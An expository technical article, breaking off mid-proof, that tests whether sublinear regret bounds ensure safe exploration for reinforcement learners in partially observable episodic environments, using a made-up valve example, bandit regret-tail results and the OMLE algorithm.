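# Regret bounds for learners that can cause catastrophes in partially observable episodic environments

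## What does low regret mean for a learner that can cause a catastrophe?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. The algorithm, or learner, doesn't know at first how its environment works, so it has to try things, and some of them turn out badly. In a video game it may only lose a few points, but when it controls a car or a chemical plant, its mistakes can kill people. Researchers use the term *safe exploration* for the problem of learning in such settings without doing unacceptable harm along the way.

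Theorists usually judge a learner by its *regret*, the difference between the reward it received while learning and the reward the best policy would have received over the same period. If a catastrophe loses far more reward than an ordinary mistake, a learner that causes many catastrophes must have high regret. Low regret might therefore be enough to ensure safe exploration without a separate theory of safety, depending on how low the regret is and which policy the learner is compared with. Both questions are harder when the learner cannot see the full state of its environment.

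### Episodes, hidden states and beliefs

The standard model for acting when the state is only partly observable is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with the example of a robot navigating an office building. The robot has a map, but its attempts to move sometimes fail, and it sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. It may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of the building but not know whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh.

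For learning over repeated attempts, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, use an episodic version. It has these parts:

- finite sets of hidden states, actions and observations;
- a fixed probability distribution over starting states;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every present state and action;
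- observation probabilities, which give the chance of each observation in every state;
- a reward for each observation, and a number of steps H.

The learner goes through K episodes of H actions each. An episode begins when the environment draws a starting state from a fixed distribution. At each step, the learner receives an observation and the associated reward and chooses an action, and the environment then moves to a new state. The next episode starts with a fresh draw from the same distribution, regardless of any damage the learner caused in the previous one. This return to the start is called the *reset*, and it rules out permanent loss by assumption.

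Liu and colleagues make the reward depend only on the observation so that rewards cannot reveal extra information about the hidden state. This matters for safety because a catastrophe counts in this model only if it shows up in what the learner observes. Harm that does not show up there affects neither the reward nor the regret.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each next action for every history of observations and actions so far in the episode. The history matters when the state is hidden, because several states may produce the same observation. A robot that reacted only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike. When the state is visible, a policy can depend on the current state alone.

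What a policy needs from the history is a *belief*, a probability for each hidden state given everything observed and done so far. Bayes' rule updates it after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

T gives the transition probabilities and O the observation probabilities. The sum computes the probability of each new state from the old belief and the action, the factor in front weights that state by how likely the observation is there, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

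Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row. The third square is a goal that the robot recognises on arrival; the other three look the same. A command to go east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the robot west, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. At first the robot gives probability 1/3 to each of the three plain squares. It tries to go east and does not see the goal. This makes it less likely that the robot started on the second square, since from there it would probably have reached the goal. The belief over the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45. After a second attempt to go east without seeing the goal, it becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0, 0.74. The robot is now fairly sure that it is at the east end, although it has seen only plain squares.

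This belief contains all the information in the history about where the robot is. The most probable state alone is not enough, because a robot that thinks one floor is only slightly more likely than another should perhaps go and read a sign, while one that is 99% sure should continue its errand.

All this assumes that the model is correct. Kaelbling and colleagues study planning, in which the robot knows the probabilities T and O and is uncertain only about its position. A learner is uncertain about these probabilities too. Its uncertainty about the hidden state starts afresh in every episode, but its uncertainty about the model carries over and shrinks only as evidence comes in.

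### The valve example

The following problem is an illustration made up for this text, small enough to compute by hand.

In each episode the learner faces a valve, which is sound or cracked with probability 1/2 each. A light beside it is red or green. One colour always means sound and the other always means cracked. This code is the same in every episode, but the learner does not know which colour means which. Opening a sound valve gives a reward of 1. Opening a cracked valve is the catastrophe and gives a reward of −C, where C = 1000. Leaving the valve closed gives a reward of 0, and the learner finds out nothing about the valve or the code. In some versions the learner can inspect the valve before choosing, which shows its condition but reduces the reward by c.

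In the terms above, the hidden state is the condition of the valve, and the code is part of the observation probabilities. There are two possible POMDPs, one for each code, and the learner spends all K episodes in one of them without knowing which.

Somebody who knew the code would open the valve only when the light meant "sound", earning 1 in half the episodes and 0 in the rest, or 0.5 per episode on average. A learner with no idea of the code would still believe the valve had a 1/2 chance of being sound, whatever the light's colour, so its expected payoff from opening would be 0.5 − 500 = −499.5.

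The larger C is, the surer a policy must be that the valve is sound before opening it. If the valve is sound with probability p, opening it has an expected payoff of p − 1000(1 − p), which is positive only if p exceeds 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. At 99%, the expected payoff is −9.01.

The valve example resembles the tiger problem, a well-known teaching example in *POMDP Tutorial*. A tiger waits behind the left or the right door, and listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Starting from even odds, one report raises the belief in that side to 0.85, and a second that agrees raises it to about 0.97. If the valve's inspection were this unreliable and the learner could repeat it, each report of "sound" would multiply the odds that the valve is sound by 0.85/0.15. Those odds would have to pass 1000 to 1 before opening was worthwhile, and four agreeing reports would be just enough, bringing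 them to about 1,031 to 1.

So when C is large, a good policy checks repeatedly, even though its only objective is to maximise expected reward. This is the intuition behind the view that maximising expected reward is enough to ensure safety. But the listener in the tiger problem knows how reliable its hearing is, while the learner at the valve still has to find out what its light means.

### Regret and its benchmark

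Write V(π) for the expected total reward of policy π in one episode, and V* for the highest value that any policy reaches. If the learner uses policy πₖ in episode k, its regret over K episodes, as Liu and colleagues define it, is

R(K) = Σₖ [V* − V(πₖ)], summed over k = 1 to K.

V* is the maximum over the policies defined above, which act on histories of observations and actions. The policy that attains it is therefore optimal for the true environment among policies that cannot observe the hidden state.

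Removing the light from the valve example shows why regret is measured against V*. Without the light, even a learner with a complete model of the problem could not tell a sound valve from a cracked one, so the best policy would leave every valve closed and earn 0. An observer who could see through the steel would earn 0.5. If regret were measured against that observer, every learner would incur at least 0.5 in each episode forever, and the total would not indicate how well it had learned. With V* as the benchmark, a learner that keeps the valve closed has zero regret, which seems right because there was nothing to learn.

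A drawback of this choice is that regret doesn't count any risk that the best policy would also take. If the light were wrong so rarely that opening the valve was still better on average, the best policy would occasionally open a cracked valve, and a learner could do the same with no regret.

With the light back in place and working, the possible policies for a single episode compare as follows.

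| What the policy does | Expected reward | Regret | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens only when the light means "sound" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the valve closed | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Opens whatever the light shows | −499.5 | 500 | 1/2 |
| Opens only when the light means "cracked" | −500 | 500.5 | 1/2 |

These figures are expectations, so they reflect the risk a policy takes and do not depend on luck. A learner that opens the valve whatever the light shows adds 500 to its regret even if the valve turns out to be sound, because V(πₖ) averages over both outcomes.

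No term of the sum can be negative either, since no policy has a value higher than V*. Good episodes therefore cannot offset the regret from a later catastrophe.

Liu and colleagues also consider a weaker aim, ending up with a policy whose value is within some small ε of V*. A learner can meet that aim even if it opened every valve while practising. Regret includes the value lost during practice, so it is the more natural measure for anyone worried about harm during learning. This is a good part of the appeal of the view under test.

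"Low" regret usually means *sublinear* regret, meaning that R(K) grows more slowly than K, so the average regret per episode goes to zero. A learner with R(K) = 10√K has a total regret of 100 after 100 episodes and 10,000 after a million. Its average regret falls from 1 to 0.01 even though the total grows a hundredfold.

A useful bound also has to hold across a whole class of environments, because otherwise a learner could meet it by guessing. A learner that assumes green means sound has zero regret under one code and 500.5 an episode under the other. A learner that never opens the valve has a regret of K/2 under both, which is linear in K. To have sublinear regret under both codes, the learner has to find out which one is true.

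### Exploration within an episode and across episodes

The view that low regret brings safety grew out of a dispute about two purposes that exploration can serve. Evan Hubinger was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment. MIRI's *January 2020 Newsletter* (2020) listed his post "Safe Exploration and Corrigibility". Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that Hubinger had conflated two notions of exploration. Hubinger accepted the distinction and built a second post on it, "Exploring Safe Exploration", which MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) lists as a clarification of the first.

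*Within-episode exploration* gathers information that the policy can use before the episode ends. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Its designers varied the game's conditions between training matches, and the system began checking how much health a certain monster had in the current match. The policy itself does this exploration, and ordinary training encourages it because the benefit comes in the same episode.

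*Across-episode exploration* gathers information for later episodes and need not increase reward in the current one. The training algorithm does this exploration, since people have designed it to try actions that the current policy would not take. The simplest method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with some small probability ε.

An inspection of the valve can be either. Take a learner that does not know the code and cares only about the present episode. At c = 0.2 it should inspect and then open the valve if it is sound, because the expected payoff is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, compared with 0 for leaving it closed. At c = 2 it should not inspect. At either value of c, the inspection result and the colour of the light together also reveal the code for all later episodes. At c = 2 that lasting knowledge is the only reason to inspect, so a learner that cares only about the present episode never has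 a reason to do so.

Hubinger argued that in an episodic POMDP, exploration within an episode comes naturally, while exploration across episodes needs an explicit incentive. That incentive can conflict with getting reward in the episode where the exploring happens. In his extreme case, a system crashes a real car to get more data about car crashes. He therefore defined safe exploration research as an effort to make across-episode exploration less damaging.

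### The claim

In an early 2020 comment on the Alignment Forum post "Exploring Safe Exploration", Jesse Clifton questioned whether safe exploration needs its own definition. He proposed treating the whole course of learning as a sequence of episodes from the POMDP and judging the algorithm by its regret over that sequence. If some outcomes are so bad that they dominate the total regret, he wrote, a low-regret algorithm "will have to be safe while still gathering some information" of use in later episodes. Safe exploration would then have the same goal as learning in general, and the need for safety would come only from the distribution of rewards.

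Clifton raised this tentatively in a few sentences, framing it as a question and apologizing in case it was pedantic. It still deserves careful testing, because much of it is right.

In the valve example, we can join the K episodes into one long process and treat the code as one more hidden state, which never changes. Exploration across episodes then becomes exploration within a single run, where later rewards can make up for early losses. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a POMDP does not separate acting from gathering information, since in general every action does some of both. This now applies to information about the code as well as the valve. If each code has probability 1/2, expected regret is 0.5K minus the expected total reward. The learner cannot affect the first term, so minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected reward over all K episodes. An ideal planner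 for the long run would explore exactly as much as the later episodes justified, given C, and would need no added safety rule.

Safety does not follow so easily. A learner with a sublinear regret bound differs from an ideal long-run planner because its total regret can keep rising, which may leave room for more catastrophes. The premise also assumes that regret counts what people care about, and it does not cover a learner that has come to pursue some goal other than the reward, which was Hubinger's original worry.

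Whether catastrophes dominate the total regret depends on K as well as C. Opening a valve blind adds 500 to the regret, while leaving it closed adds 0.5 per episode. Over ten episodes, leaving it closed adds only 5, but over 1,000 episodes it adds as much as the blind opening would have. In the version without inspections, opening a valve blind is also the only way to learn the code.

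## How many catastrophes can a regret bound allow?

To turn a regret bound into a number of catastrophes, split a policy's value into two parts. Let U(π) be the ordinary reward that policy π earns on average in an episode, leaving out the cost of catastrophes, and let p(π) be the probability that it causes a catastrophe. Then

V(π) = U(π) − C × p(π).

If one episode can contain several catastrophes, p stands for their expected number. Write U* and p* for the optimal policy, and Uₖ and pₖ for the policy the learner uses in episode k. Putting these into the definition of regret gives

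R(K) = Σₖ [(U* − Uₖ) + C(pₖ − p*)],

and rearranging gives

Σₖ (pₖ − p*) = [R(K) + Σₖ (Uₖ − U*)] / C.

The left side is the expected number of catastrophes over K episodes, minus the number the optimal policy would have caused. In the valve example, opening the valve regardless of the light has a regret of 500 and earns the same ordinary reward as the optimal policy, 0.5. The formula gives 500/1000 = 1/2, which matches the chance that the valve was cracked.

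### When R(K)/C is a ceiling

Shortening the formula to "at most R(K)/C catastrophes" can go wrong in two ways, and the example of a slightly faulty light illustrates both.

Suppose the light is wrong once in 2,000 episodes, whatever the valve's condition. When it signals "sound", opening the valve has an expected payoff of 0.9995 − 0.0005 × 1000 = 0.4995, so the optimal policy opens it. The light signals "sound" in half the episodes, so p* = 0.00025. Over 10,000 episodes, the optimal policy causes 2.5 catastrophes on average. A learner that follows this policy from the start causes just as many on average and has zero regret.

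Raising C above 1,999 removes this risk, because the expected payoff from opening the valve becomes negative and the best policy leaves it closed. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) similarly proves that, under its assumptions, control problems with a set of failure states have a finite penalty for failure above which every optimal policy is safe. Such a penalty exists only if a safe policy is available, because if every policy carries some risk, no value of C brings p* down to zero.

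The term Σ(Uₖ − U*) causes the other problem, because a reckless policy may earn more ordinary reward than the optimal one. With the same faulty light and C = 2,000, the optimal policy now leaves every valve closed, so U* and p* are both zero. A learner that still acts on the light loses only 0.00025 per episode, since its ordinary reward almost offsets the penalty for its catastrophes. After 10,000 episodes its regret is 2.5, so R(K)/C is 0.00125, but its expected number of catastrophes is 2.5, which is 2,000 times R(K)/C.

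So R(K)/C is an upper bound on the expected number of catastrophes only if the optimal policy never causes one and the learner's policies do not earn more ordinary reward in total than the optimal policy. The original valve example meets both conditions, because its light is always correct and no policy earns more than 0.5 per episode.

Even then, the limit on catastrophes may be too high to be useful. To use it to show that the chance of any catastrophe is below 1%, we would need R(K) to stay below 0.01 × C, which is 10 when C = 1000. A learner that never opens the valve is perfectly safe, but its lost reward pushes its regret past 10 after 20 episodes. We cannot tell from the bound alone whether regret comes from lost reward or catastrophes.

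### Why a worse catastrophe does not lower the count

General regret bounds grow with C, so R(K)/C need not become tiny as catastrophes get worse. If R(K) stayed the same as C grew, the ratio would become tiny for a bad enough catastrophe, which would favour the view under test.

Theorists usually prove these bounds for rewards between 0 and 1, but the rewards in the valve example run from −C to 1, a range of C + 1. To use such a theorem, we add C to every reward and divide by C + 1, then multiply the resulting bound by C + 1. If the theorem gives √K, the bound is R(K) = (C + 1)√K, and dividing by C gives a limit of (1 + 1/C)√K catastrophes. For K = 10,000, the limit is 100.1 when C is 1,000 and 100.0001 when C is 1,000,000.

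A *multi-armed bandit* shows where the square root comes from. In this simplest episodic problem, the learner picks one of several actions, called arms, in each episode and receives a random reward from that arm's fixed but unknown distribution. Suppose there are two arms, and one causes a catastrophe in 50% of episodes and the other in 49%. Telling them apart takes on the order of 10,000 trials, because chance variation hides such a small difference in fewer trials. A learner that spent 10,000 episodes on the worse arm would cause 100 more catastrophes than necessary, and 100 is the square root of 10,000. The cost C doesn't affect these numbers, because raising it doesn't make the frequencies of catastrophes easier to measure.

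No algorithm can remove the factor C + 1 from worst-case regret over all bandits. *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (2020) notes that regret scales with the length of the reward range, and cites a lower bound for rewards between 0 and 1 that puts any strategy's worst-case regret at no less than 1/20 of the smaller of √(AK) and K, where A is the number of arms. With two arms and 10,000 episodes, worst-case regret is therefore at least about 7 times the range. If every reward is either the best possible or a catastrophe, that means at least about 7 avoidable catastrophes, however large the loss from each one.

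These worst cases are rather unusual. In the example with 50% and 49%, even the optimal policy causes 4,900 catastrophes in 10,000 episodes, and nobody would deploy such a system. A learner may cause far fewer catastrophes when it can rely on more structure, such as an action it knows to be safe. But then the lower count comes from that assumption, not from the size of C.

### The valve without inspections

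The valve example has such structure, since leaving the valve closed is always safe. Suppose the learner cannot inspect the valve.

Never opening gives a regret of K/2. Opening blindly once, in the first episode, adds C/2 = 500 to the regret and reveals the code, so the total regret is 500 for any K.

Beyond 1,000 episodes, the blind opening has the lower regret, but it has an even chance of bursting the valve. No learner can have regret below the smaller of K/2 and 500 under both codes. A learner has no evidence for one code over the other until it opens a valve, so its first opening always has this even chance of a burst.

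A larger C does matter here. For K = 10,000, the learner with the lowest regret gambles if C is 1,000 and leaves the valve closed if C is 20,000. This learner knows both C and K and weighs them against each other, and it behaves as the low-regret view predicts.

A learner with sublinear regret under both codes must eventually open the valve, and increasing C only delays this. A learner that does not know K could leave the valve closed for the first C episodes and then open it without knowing the code. Its regret would stay within twice the best achievable for every K, but it would still face an even chance of a burst.

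The expected number of catastrophes also grows with the number of things the learner has to find out this way. If there are ten types of valve, each with its own code, and enough episodes to make learning every code worthwhile, the learner with the lowest regret opens one valve of each type blind. Its total regret is 5,000, and it causes five catastrophes on average, which is exactly R(K)/C.

Many algorithms don't stop after one test. Suppose a learner opens the valve blind in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, even though it already knows the code. By episode K it has done this about √K times, so its regret is about 500√K, which is sublinear. But it has caused about 50 catastrophes by episode 10,000 and will never stop causing them.

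Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) make the same criticism of standard algorithms in *Unifying PAC and Regret*. They point out that a regret bound does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones, and that a medical system with optimal regret could give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment. Many algorithms are *optimistic*, meaning that they add a bonus to the estimated value of actions they have rarely tried. In the usual designs this bonus grows slowly with the number of episodes, so the algorithm eventually retries every action, including ones that have looked terrible for a long time.

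### High-probability bounds

The calculations so far have used averages, which can hide a lot of variation. Each episode's regret already averages over the randomness within that episode, but total regret is still random because the learner chooses its policies using random data. *Expected regret* averages over this randomness too.

Theorists often prove a *high-probability bound* instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, total regret is at most some function of K and δ. The bound does not limit regret in the remaining cases, which have probability at most δ.

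Suppose a label beside the valve shows the code and is right with probability 95%. A learner that always follows the label has zero regret with probability 95%. At δ = 0.05, no high-probability bound could be better. But if the label is wrong, the learner opens every cracked valve and leaves every sound one closed, which adds 500.5 to its regret in each episode. Over 1,000 episodes, it would cause about 500 catastrophes. Its expected regret is about 25 per episode, so the total grows linearly with K.

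Dann and colleagues prove more generally that, for any high-probability regret bound of the usual form, some algorithm satisfies the bound in some environment while its expected regret grows linearly.

A common remedy is to choose δ = 1/K. In the valve example, regret is at most 500.5 per episode, so the bad cases add at most (1/K) × K × 500.5 = 500.5 to expected regret. The guarantee still allows a one-in-K chance that the learner goes wrong in every episode, and the people affected may care about that chance separately from the average.

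We also cannot always obtain the small probabilities by substituting a smaller δ into the same bound. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) explains that in standard bandit algorithms δ is an input that sets the size of the exploration bonus. A guarantee at a different δ therefore requires running a different algorithm.

Dann and colleagues propose a stronger guarantee called *Uniform-PAC*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes in which the policy falls short of the optimum by more than ε stays below a fixed polynomial in 1/ε, for every ε at once. This limit doesn't grow with K. If R(K)/C is a valid ceiling in every episode, an episode with catastrophe probability q falls short by about q when the reward range is scaled to 1. The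 guarantee therefore limits the total number of episodes in which the learner uses a policy that risky. Their algorithm, UBEV, achieves this when the learner can observe the state, with a limit that grows roughly as 1/ε².

However, the same paper proves that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a fixed limit on the number of mistakes for all two-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose a learner gives up on an arm after finitely many disappointing tries. In another bandit, where that arm is the better one, an unlucky start has some chance of making the learner avoid it forever, so the expected regret is linear. To keep expected regret sublinear in every such bandit, a learner must keep trying every arm indefinitely, including any arm that causes catastrophes. Uniform-PAC lets the learner stop, but allows a probability δ that it stopped too soon.

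### Heavy tails in algorithms with the lowest expected regret

*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) shows that bandit algorithms with excellent expected regret are prone to doing much worse than their average.

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that the expected regret of any algorithm that does reasonably well on all bandits of a given class must grow at least as fast as a certain multiple of log K. Fan and Glynn study algorithms that reach this limit exactly, among them Thompson sampling and an optimistic method called KL-UCB. Under the conditions described below, they find that the probability of regret above x is roughly

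P(R(K) > x) ≈ 1/x,

for x anywhere between a small power of K and a fixed fraction of K. The approximation is on a logarithmic scale, so it gives the power of x and not the exact probability.

This tail is about as heavy as it could be. If expected regret is of order log K, the probability that regret exceeds a fixed fraction of K can be at most of order (log K)/K, because otherwise that event alone would make the average too high. The algorithms come close to this limit. If the probability that regret exceeds x were exactly 1/x, regret between 1,000 and 10,000 would add as much to the average as regret between 10 and 100. For p above 1, the average of the pth power of regret grows roughly at least as fast as K to the power p − 1, so an algorithm with excellent average regret does poorly on measures that give extra weight to large losses.

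The usual cause is bad luck at the beginning. The best arm returns a few low rewards, so the algorithm rates it as poor and then rarely plays it, which makes the mistake very slow to correct. This takes only about log K unlucky rewards. The probability of such a run falls exponentially with its length, so for a run of about log K rewards it falls only as a power of K. Overrating a bad arm for most of the K episodes is far less likely, because it would take a number of lucky rewards proportional to K.

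The 1/x law depends on the reward distribution. Fan and Glynn prove it for families of distributions with a property they call *discrimination equivalence*. Loosely, this means that an arm with very low rewards can be almost equally different from the best and second-best arms. Gaussian rewards with known variance have this property, but rewards that take only two values don't, and those are the natural model when an arm either causes a catastrophe or doesn't.

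For two-valued rewards, the tail is lighter but still follows a power of x. In Fan and Glynn's formula for KL-UCB, the exponent is minus the logarithm of the best arm's catastrophe rate divided by the logarithm of the second-best arm's. If these rates are one in 1,000 and one in 100, the probability of regret above x falls roughly as x to the power −1.5. If the second-best arm's rate is instead one in 500, the exponent is about −1.1, so the tail gets heavier as the arms become harder to tell apart.

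The newest results suggest that this also holds well beyond simple reward families. In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) show that the set of all distributions on a bounded range lacks discrimination equivalence. For rewards that take finitely many values, they prove an upper bound on the regret tail of a generalised KL-UCB that exactly matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound.

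All these results assume that the algorithm's model of the rewards is right, and Fan and Glynn find that small errors in it can greatly increase regret. In one of their calculations, rewards take two values and the arms' average rewards are 0.8 and 0.7. The exponent is −1.34 when successive rewards are independent, as KL-UCB assumes, but it can rise to −0.58 when each reward tends to resemble the one before. If the exponent is above −1, expected regret grows as a power of K instead of as log K. In an episodic problem, the reset prevents this correlation between episodes played with the same policy, but a reset that leaves some of the old state behind could reintroduce it.

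### Lighter tails and what they cost

To make large regret less likely, Fan and Glynn also propose multiplying the amount of exploration in KL-UCB by 1 + b, which makes the tail exponent −(1 + b) or lower. Expected regret is still a multiple of log K, but a larger one. Doubling exploration therefore makes the probability of regret above x fall at least as fast as 1/x², and it also gives some protection if the reward model is wrong.

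Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2022) show that the probability cannot fall exponentially for an algorithm whose expected regret in each fixed bandit grows more slowly than every positive power of K. This includes all the standard algorithms with logarithmic regret. The probability can fall exponentially if we accept expected regret of about √K.

Their design changes only the formula for the bonus. Let n be the number of times the learner has played an arm. The standard bonus is proportional to √(log K / n), and theirs is proportional to √(K log K)/n, which is larger by a factor of √(K/n). The increase is greatest for arms the learner has rarely played, so a few bad rewards at the start no longer rule out the best arm, and the new bonus shrinks faster as n grows. With two arms, worst-case expected regret is at most of order √(K log K), and the probability of regret proportional to K falls at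 least as fast as exp(−c√K) for some constant c. No algorithm with worst-case expected regret of about √K can improve on that rate. The proof assumes that the noise in the rewards is *subgaussian*, meaning that large deviations are no more likely than under a normal distribution of some fixed width.

A follow-up paper, *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023), works out the full tradeoff between expected regret and the probability of large regret. If we allow expected regret to grow as K^(2/3), both in the worst case and in each fixed bandit, the lowest achievable probability of regret proportional to K is about exp(−K^(2/3)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million episodes, this increases the magnitude of the exponent from about 1,000 to about 10,000.

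There is much less work on episodes with several steps. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, give what they believe are the first results on the concentration of regret in episodic reinforcement learning. A high-probability bound describes the distribution of regret at only one point, so they bound the probability that regret exceeds each level above a baseline. Their exploration bonuses grow with K^α, where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. A larger α raises the bound on expected regret but makes very large regret less likely. Their theorems require finitely many states, all visible to the learner, and a positive *gap*, the smallest loss from any single wrong action.

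| Algorithm | Setting | Expected regret | Probability of regret proportional to K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the Lai–Robbins limit (Fan and Glynn) | Bandits, discrimination equivalence | order log K | about 1/K |
| KL-UCB with 1 + b times the exploration (Fan and Glynn) | Bandits, exponential families | larger multiple of log K | about K^−(1+b), or less |
| Wider early bonus (Simchi-Levi and colleagues) | Bandits, subgaussian noise | at most order √(K log K) | at most about exp(−c√K) |
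| Bonus growing with K^α (Khodadadian and Moharrami) | Episodes with visible states, positive gap | at most order K^α / gap | at most about exp(−cK^α), for α between 0 and 1 |

As before, making the catastrophe larger doesn't reduce the number of catastrophes the bounds allow. In the bounds of Simchi-Levi and colleagues, regret is divided by the width of the noise. If catastrophes are part of that noise, its width can be proportional to C, so C cancels when we count catastrophes instead of reward. The gap-based bound can get worse as C grows. Suppose the smallest loss comes from an ordinary decision worth 1. Rescaling rewards to run from 0 to 1 shrinks that loss to 1/(C + 1), which multiplies the bound by C + 1. Returning to the original units multiplies it by C + 1 again. After we divide by C, the number of catastrophes the bound allows grows roughly in proportion to C.

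Other researchers change the objective, for example by minimising a risk-sensitive form of regret, which has also been studied in POMDPs, or by separately limiting expected harm. The designs in the table keep ordinary regret and use extra exploration to make its tail lighter. With two arms, the 2022 algorithm of Simchi-Levi and colleagues keeps trying both for on the order of √K episodes, regardless of the rewards. In a clinical trial of two similar drugs, this does little harm and reduces the risk of abandoning the better one too early. But if one arm always causes a catastrophe, every extra trial of that arm causes another.

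## How quickly can regret shrink when the state is hidden?

When the learner cannot see the state, learning can take exponentially longer. In the worst case, the observations carry no information, and the learner can only guess a whole sequence of actions and see how the episode ends.

### The combination lock

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford proved in 2016 that the number of episodes needed to find a near-optimal policy for a POMDP can grow exponentially with episode length. Liu and colleagues restate the result with a problem that works like a combination lock. Each step offers A actions, and only one sequence of actions is correct. The environment starts in a good state and stays there until a wrong action moves it to a bad state for the rest of the episode. Good and bad states produce the same observations until the last step, when the learner receives 1 if the state is still good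 and 0 otherwise.

A failed attempt rules out only the sequence that the learner tried, because nothing shows where it went wrong. With two actions and 20 steps at which the choice matters, there are 2²⁰ sequences, about a million. A learner that tries them in random order needs about 524,000 episodes on average to find the one that works. If it could see the state, it would notice each wrong action immediately and need at most 20 failed attempts.

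Now suppose that every failed attempt is a catastrophe with C = 1000, and that the learner can decline to try, for a reward of 0. Searching for the sequence would cause about 524,000 catastrophes on average and add about 525 million to the regret, while declining adds 1 per episode. Always declining therefore gives the lowest regret unless the learner expects more than about 525 million episodes, which is roughly what the view under test implies.

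The lock also limits regret directly. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs*, prove that for some problems of this kind every learner has regret of at least

(1/20) × √(A^(H−1) × K)

once K is at least A^(H−1). With 2²⁰ sequences, average regret is still at least about 0.05 per episode after a million episodes and 0.005 after 100 million. They also give an algorithm whose regret grows with √K in every finite POMDP, however uninformative the observations are. Sublinear regret is therefore always possible in this setting, but the factor in front of √K grows exponentially with H, so the guarantee may mean nothing for any realistic number of episodes.

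### The revealing condition

To get useful bounds, theorists assume that observations carry some information about the state. The usual assumption concerns the observation matrix, whose entries give the probability of each observation (row) in each hidden state (column). Liu and colleagues call a POMDP *weakly revealing* if this matrix's smallest singular value is at least some α > 0 at every step. If two beliefs about the state differ by a vector of length x, the resulting observation probabilities then differ by a vector of length at least αx. This single-step version of the condition requires at least as many possible observations as states.

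For the valve, suppose the light is right with probability q and green means sound:

| | Sound valve | Cracked valve |
|---|---|---|
| Green light | q | 1 − q |
| Red light | 1 − q | q |

The singular values of this matrix are 1 and |2q − 1|, so α can be at most |2q − 1|. This limit is 1 for a perfect light, 0.7 for a light that is right 85% of the time, and 0.1 for one that is right 55% of the time. At q = 0.5 both columns are the same, so α is zero and no amount of data from the light can distinguish a cracked valve from a sound one.

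Even a fairly dependable warning can have a small α if it rarely appears. Suppose an intact valve always shows green, and a cracked one shows red 1% of the time and green otherwise. A red light then proves the valve is cracked, but α is about 0.007 because the two states look alike in nearly every episode.

α is not a measure of safety, because it treats all differences between states alike. Two harmless states that look the same make α zero just as surely as a harmless state and a deadly one. A high α doesn't mean that the learner knows how to read the observations either. In the original valve example, each situation that matters has its own signal: sound, cracked, left closed, opened safely and burst. So α = 1 under both codes, and yet a learner without inspections has to risk a burst to find out which code is true.

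### Optimistic maximum likelihood estimation

Liu and colleagues' algorithm, *optimistic maximum likelihood estimation* or OMLE, achieves low regret in every weakly revealing POMDP. The learner must know the numbers of states, actions and observations and a value of α that the true environment satisfies. It proceeds as follows:

1. List every model of the environment that has the right size and satisfies the revealing condition.
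2. Find the best policy for each model on the list, and pick the model that promises the highest expected reward.
3. Follow that model's best policy for one episode and record the actions and observations.
4. Compute how probable each model makes all the data so far, and keep the models whose log-likelihood is within β of the best. Then return to step 2.

The tolerance β keeps an unlucky run from making the learner discard the true model. It grows roughly with the number of unknown probabilities, H(S²A + SO), where S and O are the numbers of states and observations. A model stays on the list until the data are more than e^β times as likely under the best-fitting model as under that model. For β = 10, e^β is about 22,000.

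The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, regret after k episodes is at most √k times a polynomial in S, A, O, H, 1/α and log(K/δ), for every k up to K. In general, no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than √k. An earlier method by Jin and co-authors achieved only k^(2/3).

The algorithm is not practical, though, because a direct implementation takes time exponential in the number of unknown probabilities. Even finding the best policy for a single, fully known POMDP is PSPACE-complete, so researchers expect that no efficient method exists for all cases.

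### Why optimism tries actions that may be dangerous

In the valve example without inspections, the list in step 1 contains two models, one for each code. Under either model, the best policy earns 0.5 per episode, while leaving the valve closed earns 0. OMLE picks one of the codes, say "green means sound", and opens the valve at the first green light. If the guess is wrong, the valve bursts. This was impossible under the chosen code, so OMLE removes that code from the list and makes no further mistakes.

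On average this loses about as much as a single blind opening, which is a good result for 10,000 episodes. But OMLE does the same when K is only 10 or C is a million, and in those cases leaving the valve closed would be far better. The size of C doesn't affect its choice because neither model predicts a catastrophe under its own best policy. The danger is that the model may be wrong, and OMLE never weighs that possibility against the reward.

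More generally, an optimistic learner finds an action attractive if a single model on the list makes it both profitable and harmless, even if a thousand others predict an explosion. The learner stops trying the action only when the data have ruled out the favourable models, and often only taking the action can supply those data. A learner that planned for the worst model on the list would never open the valve, which is safe but has regret K/2.

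### How the proof turns regret into prediction error

Optimism makes the regret proof fairly simple. As long as the true model is on the list, the model that OMLE chooses promises at least V*, because OMLE picks the highest promise. Write Ṽₖ(πₖ) for the reward that the chosen model promises in episode k. Then

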